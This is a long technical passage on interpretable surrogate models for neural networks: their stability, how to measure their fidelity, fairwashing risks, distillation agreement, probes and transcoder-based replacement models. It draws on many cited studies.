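Their method for stabilising a tree treats each split as a small search with its own risk of a lucky winner. It compares the best split with each rival and estimates the probability $p$ that a new set of samples would reverse their order. It adds up these probabilities over all rivals, and if the total exceeds a limit $\alpha$, it draws more samples. For a single rival, the number needed is about

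$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the current number and $Z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. If 10,000 samples leave a 30% chance of reversal and the limit is 10%, the split needs about 60,000. If two splits are almost equally good, $Z_p$ is close to zero and the number becomes enormous.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to a forest that diagnoses severe depression from answers to 88 questions. They replaced it with a tree that requires answers to at most five, allowing up to 500,000 samples per split. The most common tree structure appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions and agreed with the forest on 90% of cases. A psychiatrist could use any of these trees for screening, but if a question's position in the tree changed between repetitions, that position would be weak evidence of the question's importance to the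 forest.

The disagreement can also concern matters with legal consequences, such as whether a model treats men and women differently. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues studied how an organisation could use a surrogate to make an unfair model look fair. They trained four kinds of model, including a deep neural network, on each of four datasets about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit. They then fitted surrogates to each model's predictions under 300 different limits on unfairness. One of their measures, *statistical parity*, is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. On the income data, the network's rates of predicting a high income for men and women differed by 16 percentage points.

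For every model and measure of unfairness that they report, they found a logistic regression less than half as unfair as the model it copied. These regressions still agreed with the models they copied more than 92% of the time on the income data, 96% on marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit. Results were similar for people whose data had not been used to fit the surrogates.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and the surrogate agrees with the network on a share $q$ of people. If all the disagreements narrow the gap between the groups, they can reduce it by up to $2(1-q)$. At 92% agreement, that is 16 percentage points, enough to hide the income network's entire gap. At 99%, it is only two points. High fidelity limits how misleading a surrogate can be about group differences, but the usual fidelity scores are too low for this limit to help much.

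A surrogate can even score well on a model it was not fitted to. One logistic regression that Aïvodji and colleagues fitted to the income network agreed with the network on 95% of people, and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. Its fidelity mostly reflected predictions that all four models shared, so it was little evidence of what was particular to the network.

An organisation with 360 surrogates to choose from could publish whichever one suits it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes comparing the surrogate's fidelity between groups as a partial check. A large difference is suspicious, but any imperfect surrogate will show some difference, and no known check catches every case.

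Reporting all the good candidates instead of only the winner can at least expose this problem. Aïvodji and colleagues computed the range of unfairness among logistic regressions at a given level of fidelity. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, so a single surrogate was less informative about the income network. If every surrogate above a chosen fidelity gives a feature a positive weight, that conclusion doesn't depend on which one is chosen. The surrogates could still all be wrong in the same way, especially if they come from the same family or use the same samples.

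### Proving that a surrogate is exact

These disagreements would matter less if one could prove that a surrogate matches the network everywhere. A single input with different outputs disproves a match, as Renftle and colleagues note, but someone who can only query the network can't prove a match by testing examples. If the two agree on 5,000 random samples, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.06% of inputs drawn in the same way. They could still disagree on rare inputs or on inputs that an attacker chooses.

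With full access to both models, how hard they are to compare depends on their type. Two decision trees are easy to compare. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so a program only has to check whether any overlapping boxes from the two trees have different classes. For two trees with 1,000 leaves each, that is at most a million pairs. But according to the survey by Vidal and Ferry, comparing one tree with an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

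*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether the outputs of two ReLU networks ever differ by at least a given amount $\varepsilon$. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves the same for finding an input on which two networks choose different classes. Fixing which units are on restricts the inputs to a region where both networks are linear, and linear programming quickly finds their largest difference there. The problem is hard because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

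A simple surrogate doesn't remove this difficulty. Even if the surrogate is a constant, we have to determine whether the network's output ever strays far from it, and questions of this type about a single ReLU network are already NP-complete. These results describe the worst case, and a program can often settle the question for a small network. We can still search through many surrogates, but there may be no practical way to certify the best one.

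One compromise is to require an exact match only on plausible inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe how to convert an ensemble of trees into a "born-again tree", the smallest single tree with identical outputs. The conversion can cover the whole input space, one box within it, or only the regions that contain data. The restricted versions don't guarantee identical outputs elsewhere.

### Eight methods that fit the same kind of surrogate

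Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods for explaining a network are the same procedure with different settings. Each fits a linear model to the network around one input $x_0$, although the inventors of several methods never presented them as surrogates. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures how poorly the linear model fits. The loss is the squared difference between either the outputs or the gradients of the linear model and the network. The last column applies each method to the function $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$.

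| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds normally distributed noise | Outputs | 6 |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normally distributed noise | Gradients | 6 |
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients | 9 |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies the input by a number close to 1 | Gradients | 18 |
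| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with LIME's weights | Outputs | 9 |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with weights from game theory | Outputs | 9 |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature to zero at a time | Change in output | 9 |

SmoothGrad is usually defined as the average of the network's gradients at many noisy copies of the input. A linear model has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, so matching gradients means choosing $w$ to minimise the average of $\lVert \nabla f(x_0 + \xi) - w \rVert^2$ over the noise $\xi$. The mean minimises average squared error, so the best $w$ is exactly SmoothGrad's average.

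The coefficients 6, 9 and 18 are all correct. The slope of $x^2$ at 3 is 6, and removing the feature lowers the output from 9 to 0. Scaling the input by $1 + t$ for a small $t$ raises the output by about $18t$. These are different quantities, so people who compare them as rival estimates of the feature's importance will mistake the differences for disagreement.

A search over these eight methods would therefore cover only one family of surrogate, and it would have no neutral way to rank them. Han and colleagues tested seven of them on a network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed. Each group of methods did best on the kind of change used in its own definition. The methods that scale or remove features did best when features were replaced with zero,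 and SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when noise was added.

### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues put this dependence on the neighbourhood into a theorem. Let $G$ be the family of surrogates and $\ell(f, g, x)$ the error of surrogate $g$ at input $x$. They define the distance between the network and the family as

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

Each surrogate in $G$ has a largest error over all inputs, and $d(f, G)$ is the smallest of these errors. By the theorem, if a surrogate $g^*$ from $G$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood of $x_0$, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of $x_0$ is at least $d(f, G)$.

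The proof takes two steps. Since $g^*$ belongs to $G$, its largest error can't be below the smallest such value in the family:

$$\max_{x} \; \ell(f, g^*, x) \;\ge\; \min_{g \in G} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x) = d(f, G)$$

The second neighbourhood consists of the points on the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where $g^*$ is most wrong, so it contains the large error. The proof doesn't use $\varepsilon$ or the method of fitting the surrogate, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of $d$.

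Suppose $f(x) = |x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, the surrogates are linear, and the error is the absolute difference. The best linear surrogate over the whole range is the constant ½, whose largest error is ½, so $d(f, G) = ½$. Around $x_0 = 0.5$, the surrogate $g^*(x) = x$ equals $f$ for all positive inputs, but at −1 it outputs −1 instead of 1, an error of 2. The segment from 0.5 to −1 is the neighbourhood that the theorem guarantees.

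This theorem is a weaker obstacle than its name suggests. The classical no free lunch theorems concern the average performance of learning algorithms over all possible problems, whereas this one only rules out a single surrogate that is good in every neighbourhood. A search can fit a new surrogate in each. The second neighbourhood may also be very large or full of inputs that never occur. Adding families to the search can reduce $d(f, G)$, because $G$ then includes all of their members. If additive models are included, the distance to $|x|$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The result is still a good reason not to ask for the best surrogate without naming a neighbourhood, which is the main conclusion Han and colleagues draw from it.

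To choose a method, they propose a test called *model recovery*. A method passes if, when the network belongs to the surrogate family, some setting of the method's noise makes it return the network exactly. Suppose the network computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is (10, 1). C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients return the weights, 2 and 3. The other five methods multiply each weight by the feature's value and return 20 and 3, so they fail the test on continuous data. Their results make the first feature look more important, although the output is more sensitive to the second.

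Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add noise for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for features that are either on or off. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input can also be made suitable for continuous features with a small change to the loss. For features with several discrete values, they find none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one with appropriate noise.

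The test can rule out methods, but it can't show that a method will work on a deep network. A method passes if it recovers a linear function when the target is linear, but deep networks are difficult because they are nonlinear. The test also doesn't help us choose between a linear model and a tree.

### Choosing the neighbourhood first

The best response to the theorem is to decide which inputs matter before starting the search. For example, a doctor might want to know how a risk score responds when blood pressure changes by up to 10 points and everything else stays the same. Once the neighbourhood is fixed, every surrogate is tested on the same inputs, so their scores are comparable. The search also needs only a twelfth as many queries. Each input takes 30 fits and 5,000 queries, so 10,000 inputs take 50 million queries, which the image classifier in the cost table could answer in about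 seven hours.

A simple surrogate also often fits better when it only has to approximate the model over a small neighbourhood of inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Poyiadzi et al., 2026) fits linear surrogates with a fixed number of coefficients and gives a guarantee for a stated neighbourhood. Both the guarantee and the measured fit improved as the neighbourhood shrank, except on the COMPAS reoffending data, where the model seemed to have little local structure to capture.

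In the same experiments, about 1,000 samples were enough in practice for a surrogate with five coefficients, and after that the remaining error came from the surrogate's form. A search over families might reduce that error, but more queries can't. The formal guarantee requires far more samples, about $10^{11}$ for an error tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence on the income data. Collecting them would take 28 hours for one input, even at a million queries per second.

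In high dimensions, the neighbourhood a person cares about may be too large for any linear surrogate. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) proves this for two classes that lie on concentric spheres. Any linear explanation with a reasonable error covers a share of the data that shrinks exponentially with the number of features. An additive model separates the two spheres completely, so trying several kinds of surrogate would succeed here, while shrinking the neighbourhood would hardly help.

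## What do fidelity scores reveal, and what do they hide?

Choosing the inputs in advance makes fidelity scores comparable, but a high score can still mean very little. If a network gives the same answer on 95% of inputs, a surrogate that always gives that answer will agree with it 95% of the time. A low score is ambiguous too, because the surrogate may be poorly trained rather than too simple.

### What goes into a score

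"Fidelity" has no fixed scale. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines it as an error, so lower values are better, whereas higher values are better for agreement and $R^2$. The score depends even more on which output is compared. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) used linear models to copy a network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They fitted one model to the words in the summaries for each of the 8,922 codes. Averaged over codes, the surrogate had an AUC of 0.98 against the network's decisions, but an F1 score of only 0.05.

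AUC depends only on how a model ranks the summaries, while F1 depends on which codes it assigns. Wood-Doughty and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.5 to outputs that were not proper probabilities, which probably explains part of the gap. Their surrogate could help someone find the summaries most likely to receive a given code, but it predicted poorly which codes the network would assign.

An average score also depends on where the test inputs lie. Burger trained a network with two hidden layers on two crescents of points, picked 50 inputs almost exactly on the network's decision boundary, and fitted a logistic regression around each. The table shows the results on fresh samples. "Skill" is calculated like $R^2$, as the improvement over a constant prediction.

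| Distance from the input | Share of samples | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall error is an average of the regional errors, weighted by each region's share of the samples. More than three quarters of the samples are far from the inputs being explained, so the respectable overall skill of 0.74 mostly describes the surrogate's performance far from those inputs. At the 50 inputs being explained, the surrogate's probability was off by an average of 19 percentage points.

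Burger's measure can also use a reference other than a constant. If $D(g, f)$ is the mean squared difference between surrogate $g$ and network $f$, and $r$ is the reference, then

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

Suppose a large tree has an $R^2$ of 0.90 and a linear surrogate has 0.88. The tree's skill relative to the linear surrogate is 1 − 0.10/0.12, or about 0.17, which may not justify the extra effort of reading the tree.

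Finally, scoring a surrogate on the samples used to fit it inflates its fidelity score. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) avoids this by choosing a separate neighbourhood for scoring after the surrogate is fitted. LIME did poorly on this test wherever the boundary near an input differed from the boundary that best fits the whole dataset.

### Rare classes

Suppose a network approves 950 of 1,000 loan applications and rejects 50. A surrogate that approves every application agrees with the network on 95% of them, although it contains no information about how the network decides. A second surrogate also agrees on 95%, but it identifies 40 of the 50 rejections and wrongly rejects 40 applications that the network approves.

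| | Approve everyone | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all applications | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement where the network approves | 100% | 96% |
| Agreement where the network rejects | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Calculating agreement separately for each class exposes the problem at once. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this as an option for imbalanced data. Anyone who prefers a single number can use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

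$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if each model's approvals were randomly reassigned among the applications. Surrogate C approves 92% of applications, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878, and kappa is 0.072/0.122, or 0.59. For the surrogate that approves everyone, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.95, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that several other measures use this formula and differ only in how they calculate the two quantities.

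Pooling can hide rare classes in other measures too. The surrogate for medical codes has an F1 score of 0.42 when pooled over all its decisions, because common codes then dominate the score. Its F1 score is 0.05 when every code has equal weight.

### Close calls

A surrogate agrees with the network most easily on inputs far from the decision boundary. If the surrogate's score for each class is within $\eta$ of the network's, it can choose a different class only where the network's top two scores are within $2\eta$ of each other. Even a mediocre surrogate therefore achieves high agreement on a test set with few inputs near the boundary.

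In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) measured this effect on copies that match the original network far more closely than any readable surrogate does. Quantization rounds a network's weights to fewer bits to save memory. In a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs, rounding to 6 bits changed the predicted class of 3.4% of test images. Among the fifth of images with the smallest gap between the top two scores, it changed 16.9%. Since a fifth of 16.9% is 3.4%, virtually all the changes were in that group. In a network trained on the full dataset, rounding changed 5.3% of predictions overall and 24.5% in the small-gap group, even though accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

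For a person whose application was a close call, the second figure is the relevant one.

### Comparing the boundaries themselves

One can also compare two decision boundaries without relying on test data. Kiselev cuts a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space, lays a grid over it, and asks each model for the class at every grid point. A cell belongs to a model's boundary if its corners have different classes. If $S$ and $S'$ are the two sets of boundary cells, the *Jaccard distance* between them is

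$$J = 1 - \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

which is 0 for identical boundaries and 1 for boundaries with no cell in common.

For a network that reads handwritten digits, rounding to 8 bits did not change the predicted class of any test image, but the Jaccard distance between the decision boundaries before and after rounding was 0.43. At 4 bits, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.3%, while the distance rose to 0.97. A small shift in the boundary can produce a distance this large, because on a fine grid the boundary is only about one cell wide, and moving it by a single cell can leave almost no overlap.

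It therefore helps to estimate how far the boundary moved. Let $m$ be the gap between the network's top two scores at an input and $m'$ the gap between the copy's scores for the same two classes. The boundary near that input has moved by roughly

$$\frac{|m' - m|}{\lVert \nabla m \rVert}$$

At 8 bits, the median shift was 0.002. By a similar estimate, about 90% of the test images were at least 0.18 from the boundary, so the shift was tiny by comparison. The Jaccard distance is more useful for detecting that a boundary has changed than for judging how much the change matters.

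*Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) instead measures agreement on random inputs drawn evenly from the full range of every feature. In one of its two-feature examples, a neural network and another nonlinear classifier were each 94% accurate, so they must have agreed on at least 88% of the test data, but they agreed on only 45% of the whole input space. Conversely, a logistic regression and a decision tree agreed on 95% of the space, but their accuracies differed by 12 percentage points because many test inputs fell into the thin strips where they disagreed.

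Santos and colleagues present the two kinds of agreement as complementary. Low agreement across the space is a warning that the models may diverge if the data change. But when images have thousands of pixels, inputs drawn from across the space look like static, and agreement on them is little evidence of agreement on photographs.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Even perfect fidelity would only show that a surrogate matches the network. To test how much such a match reveals about the data, Eshbaugh trained three models on each of three small regression tasks: a network, a linear model fitted to the true values, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. The *linearity score* $\lambda$ is the surrogate's $R^2$ against the network's outputs. The other columns show each model's $R^2$ against the true values for the first two tasks.

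| Task | $\lambda$ | Linear model trained on the data | Network | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \sin x$, with noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The first task, fitting $x \sin x$ over the range from −4 to 4, is a sanity check. The function has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the best straight line is flat, and a network that fits the function well must have a linearity score near zero.

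The insurance surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's output, but it predicts real costs less well than a linear model trained without the network. The remaining 8% evidently includes much of what makes the network better than a linear model.

A linear surrogate cannot beat a linear model fitted directly to the true costs on the data used for fitting, because least squares gives the best linear predictor there. The size of the gap, 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11, is harder to explain. If all the scores came from the same large sample, the two linear models would differ only by the linear part of the network's errors. That part would account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of 0.13 for all the network's errors. A linear correction would then raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hardly plausible for medical costs, so some of the gap probably comes from chance differences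 between samples or from the way the surrogate was fitted.

The third task was to predict California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models only on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested them on the poorest and richest districts as well. The errors are root mean squared errors against the true prices.

| Districts | $\lambda$ | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
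| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

In the richest districts, the surrogate matched the network about as well as it did in the middle group, but it predicted prices better than the network did. The network made errors on unfamiliar data, and the surrogate's departures from the network's predictions happened to bring it closer to the actual prices.

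Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the poorest districts to highly nonlinear behaviour, but the score may be low because predicted prices vary less among those districts. $R^2$ compares the surrogate's error with the variance of the network's output. If the error stayed the same and the variance halved, $\lambda$ would fall from 0.65 to 1 − 0.35/0.5 = 0.30 without any change in how nonlinear the network is. This makes scores from different sets of inputs hard to compare. For example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports a score of 0.30 for linear LIME around single inputs, also on California Housing, but this doesn't show that a local fit is worse than Eshbaugh's global one.

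The study is small, with three datasets and networks of one or two hidden layers. Other surrogates have done better than models trained directly on the data. The linear surrogate for medical codes had an average AUC of 0.90 against the true codes, compared with 0.60 for a logistic regression trained on them directly and 0.91 for the network. Copying the network may have worked better because many codes are rare and have few positive examples in the true labels, while the network gives a probability for every code on every summary. But the directly trained model had a higher share of correct codes among its top eight for each summary, at 55% compared with 48% for the surrogate.

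A surrogate's fidelity can't show what the network fails to capture. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) demonstrates this in a mathematical model where the original lacks part of the truth. The surrogate learns only from the original's outputs, so as the missing part grows, its error against the original stays the same while its error against the truth increases.

### Copies that should have been perfect

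A surrogate can have a low fidelity score even when it is complex enough to match the network. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, a study of *distillation*, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher". They trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a student could have copied its teacher perfectly by arriving at the same weights.

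With a small network for handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. With a 56-layer network for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added many artificial images to the student's training data. Some of the less faithful students were more accurate than their teachers, which would have been impossible if they had copied them exactly.

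Stanton and colleagues found that the student differed from the teacher mainly because training failed to produce a match even on the training images. In a 20-layer network, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The researchers also considered whether the student matched the teacher on the training images but diverged elsewhere. More varied images should help in that case, but they helped only slightly.

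They then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25%, training still got stuck on a poor copy. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Gradient descent could find the perfect copy only when the student started close enough to the teacher's weights.

Least squares finds the best linear surrogate directly, so with enough samples, a low fidelity score reflects the limits of linear models. A low score for a tree is harder to interpret, because soft decision trees learn by gradient descent and ordinary trees grow by greedy splits, and either method may miss a better tree of the same size.

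*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never agreed fully with their teachers, although on small datasets students that matched their teachers better gained more from distillation. For language models, *SRA* (2026) compared the tokens that student and teacher ranked most likely at each position. They differed at about 14% of positions, and substituting the teacher's choice at just those positions almost restored the teacher's performance. The student therefore lacked most of the teacher's advantage despite 86% agreement. Disagreements also accumulate over a text. If they occurred independently at this rate, the two models would agree on every token of a 20-token sentence only about 5% of the time.

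### A yardstick from retraining

If even an identical network can't be copied perfectly, 100% fidelity is an unrealistic standard for a simple surrogate. A better standard is how often the target network agrees with a second network trained in the same way from a different *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures how much the decision boundary varies between training runs by the share of inputs on which two such networks disagree.

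Agreement between two training runs of the same network can be well below 100%. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), repeated runs agreed on at most 93.7% of test inputs, even with all the random seeds fixed and only tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic remaining. The two networks being compared should have the same architecture, because Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues found in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022) that decision boundaries look very similar across runs of one architecture but visibly different across architectures.

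Suppose a constant surrogate agrees with the network on 60% of inputs, a decision tree on 85%, and a retrained network on 94%. The tree covers 25 of the 34 percentage points between the constant surrogate and the retrained network, or 74%. An outside auditor usually can't make this comparison, because retraining requires the original data.

Two models may also have high agreement only because both are good at the task. Stanton and colleagues point out that two classifiers that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. With two classes, two classifiers that are each 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of inputs. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) corrects for this by applying kappa to the models' mistakes, so that a score of 0 means the models share no more errors than chance would produce.

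Stanton and colleagues used a different check, which works for any surrogate. They trained a second student on an unrelated teacher and measured how well it agreed with the first teacher. It often did nearly as well as the student trained to copy that teacher. Suppose a tree fitted to one network agrees with that network on 85% of inputs, and a tree fitted to another network agrees with the first network on 84%. Then only one percentage point of the agreement is specific to the first network.

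### Same answers, different reasons

People usually want a surrogate to find out why a network gives its answers, but fidelity scores only measure how closely the surrogate's answers match the network's. In one experiment, Burger fitted linear surrogates to a random forest that predicts income from six features. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted one surrogate using similar real records and another after shuffling each feature separately among those records. The mean squared error was almost the same, at 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the most important feature changed for 20% of the people, compared with 8% when Burger only redrew the records.

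Some fidelity scores can be perfect even when an explanation gives the wrong reasons for a prediction. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* reports a perfect fidelity of 1.00 for SHAP, a method that divides each prediction's difference from the average among the features. The score measures whether these shares add up to that difference, which SHAP is designed to ensure. If a model has two features and a prediction is 0.5 above average, the shares add up correctly whichever feature gets the whole 0.5.

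To test whether two models answer for the same reasons, we have to change the input and compare their responses. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*, to find out whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. None of the models was trained to copy another, but the question is the same. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded each model's log-odds for its answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed.

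For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation between their log-odds was 0.72, but that between their responses to deleted text was only 0.45 for sentences and 0.17 for single words. Two models could therefore give similar answers while relying on different parts of the text.

Part of this gap comes from pooling the questions. Most models lean towards "yes" when the answer is yes and towards "no" when it is no, and this alone produces a high correlation. Among questions with the same correct answer, the typical correlation between log-odds fell to between 0.41 and 0.50, close to the 0.43 for the effects of deleting sentences. On questions that both models got right, the correlation was about 0.2 for log-odds and over 0.5 for deletions, so the models were more similar in which sentences affected their answers than in how confident they were.

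The match also varied from question to question. For the third of questions where a single sentence strongly supported the answer, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for random guessing. For the remaining questions, it did so only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when it would be right about GPT-4o.

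## Do surrogates built from a network's internal features do better?

The last layer of a deep classifier is a linear classifier, so the network's score is exactly linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer, however sharply the decision boundary bends in the original input space. In Knauth's toy network, the last hidden layer outputs 13 and 0 for the input (2, 1), and the score is 13 − 4 × 0 − 5 = 8. The same weights apply to every input, whatever its activation region.

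A linear surrogate can thus match a network perfectly if it uses the right features. The best linear fit to parity has an $R^2$ of 0 on the original bits, but 1 on the hidden units of the network that computes parity. Those units are easy to interpret because each one measures how far the number of ones exceeds a threshold. Units in large trained networks are usually much harder to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) notes that a single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated concepts, perhaps because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Using internal features removes the problem of the curved boundary, but someone then has to work out what the features mean.

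### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train on a layer's outputs to predict some property of the input, such as sentence length. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and researchers used it to find a great deal of information in networks' internal states.

A probe learns labels chosen by the researcher instead of the network's outputs, so it is not a surrogate. It can succeed even if the network never uses the property those labels describe. In the parity network, the first hidden unit outputs the number of ones, so a probe can tell with perfect accuracy whether most of the bits are ones, although no part of the network uses that information. Like any linear model with many features, a probe can also fit random labels when it has too few training examples.

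Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that probe scores can be misleading. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they looked for a single neuron that detects it. The chosen neurons had a nearly perfect average AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained its phrase. This can happen when a phrase is rare. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 100,000 positions, and a neuron fires on every occurrence and on 1% of all other positions. Its AUC is 0.995, yet about 999 out of 1,000 firings occur where the phrase is absent.

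To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to change the internal state and see whether the output changes.

### How to build a replacement model

Most large language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and small networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list.

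A *sparse autoencoder* converts such a list into a much longer one in which nearly all entries are zero, then reconstructs the original from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few nonzero entries, in the hope that each entry will represent one recognisable concept. A *transcoder* is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a computation rather than describing a state.

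Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used *cross-layer* transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs.

1. Run the original model on a large amount of text and record the input $x^\ell$ and output $y^\ell$ of the MLP in each layer $\ell$.
2. Compute the features of each layer, $a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$. JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger numbers alone.
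3. Predict each MLP's output from the features of its own layer and all earlier layers:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

4. Train the matrices to minimise the squared error $\lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features.
5. Put the predictions in place of the MLPs and leave the attention layers as they are. The result is a *replacement model*.

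The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied a *local* replacement model, which they built separately for each prompt. They added each prediction's error back in and froze the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. This model's outputs match the original model's exactly, but only because of the added errors. The researchers compare it to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

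With attention frozen, each feature's total is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the prompt, so researchers can draw the computation as a graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for their first letters, and these promote "DAG".

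Such a graph is much harder to read than an ordinary surrogate. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Freezing attention also leaves out part of the computation. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

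### Agreement from 0% to 98.7%

In 2026, researchers reported very different agreement figures for models with replaced parts. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) ran Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on web text. They replaced its internal state at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run normally. The loss in the table is the average negative log probability of the actual next token, in bits.

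| Layer | Agreement on the most likely token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 15.2 |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.1 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.7 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.7 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.9 |
| 28 | 49.6% | 7.8 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.2 |
| Original model | 100% | 5.3 |

A uniform guess over all tokens has a loss of 17.0, so a reconstruction at layer 4 destroys nearly all of the model's ability to predict tokens. Reconstructions at early layers were less accurate, and the later layers amplified their errors. But the scores near zero may be partly due to the test, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept a fixed number of the largest features, which isn't necessarily the rule an autoencoder was trained to use. GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, showed little difference between layers.

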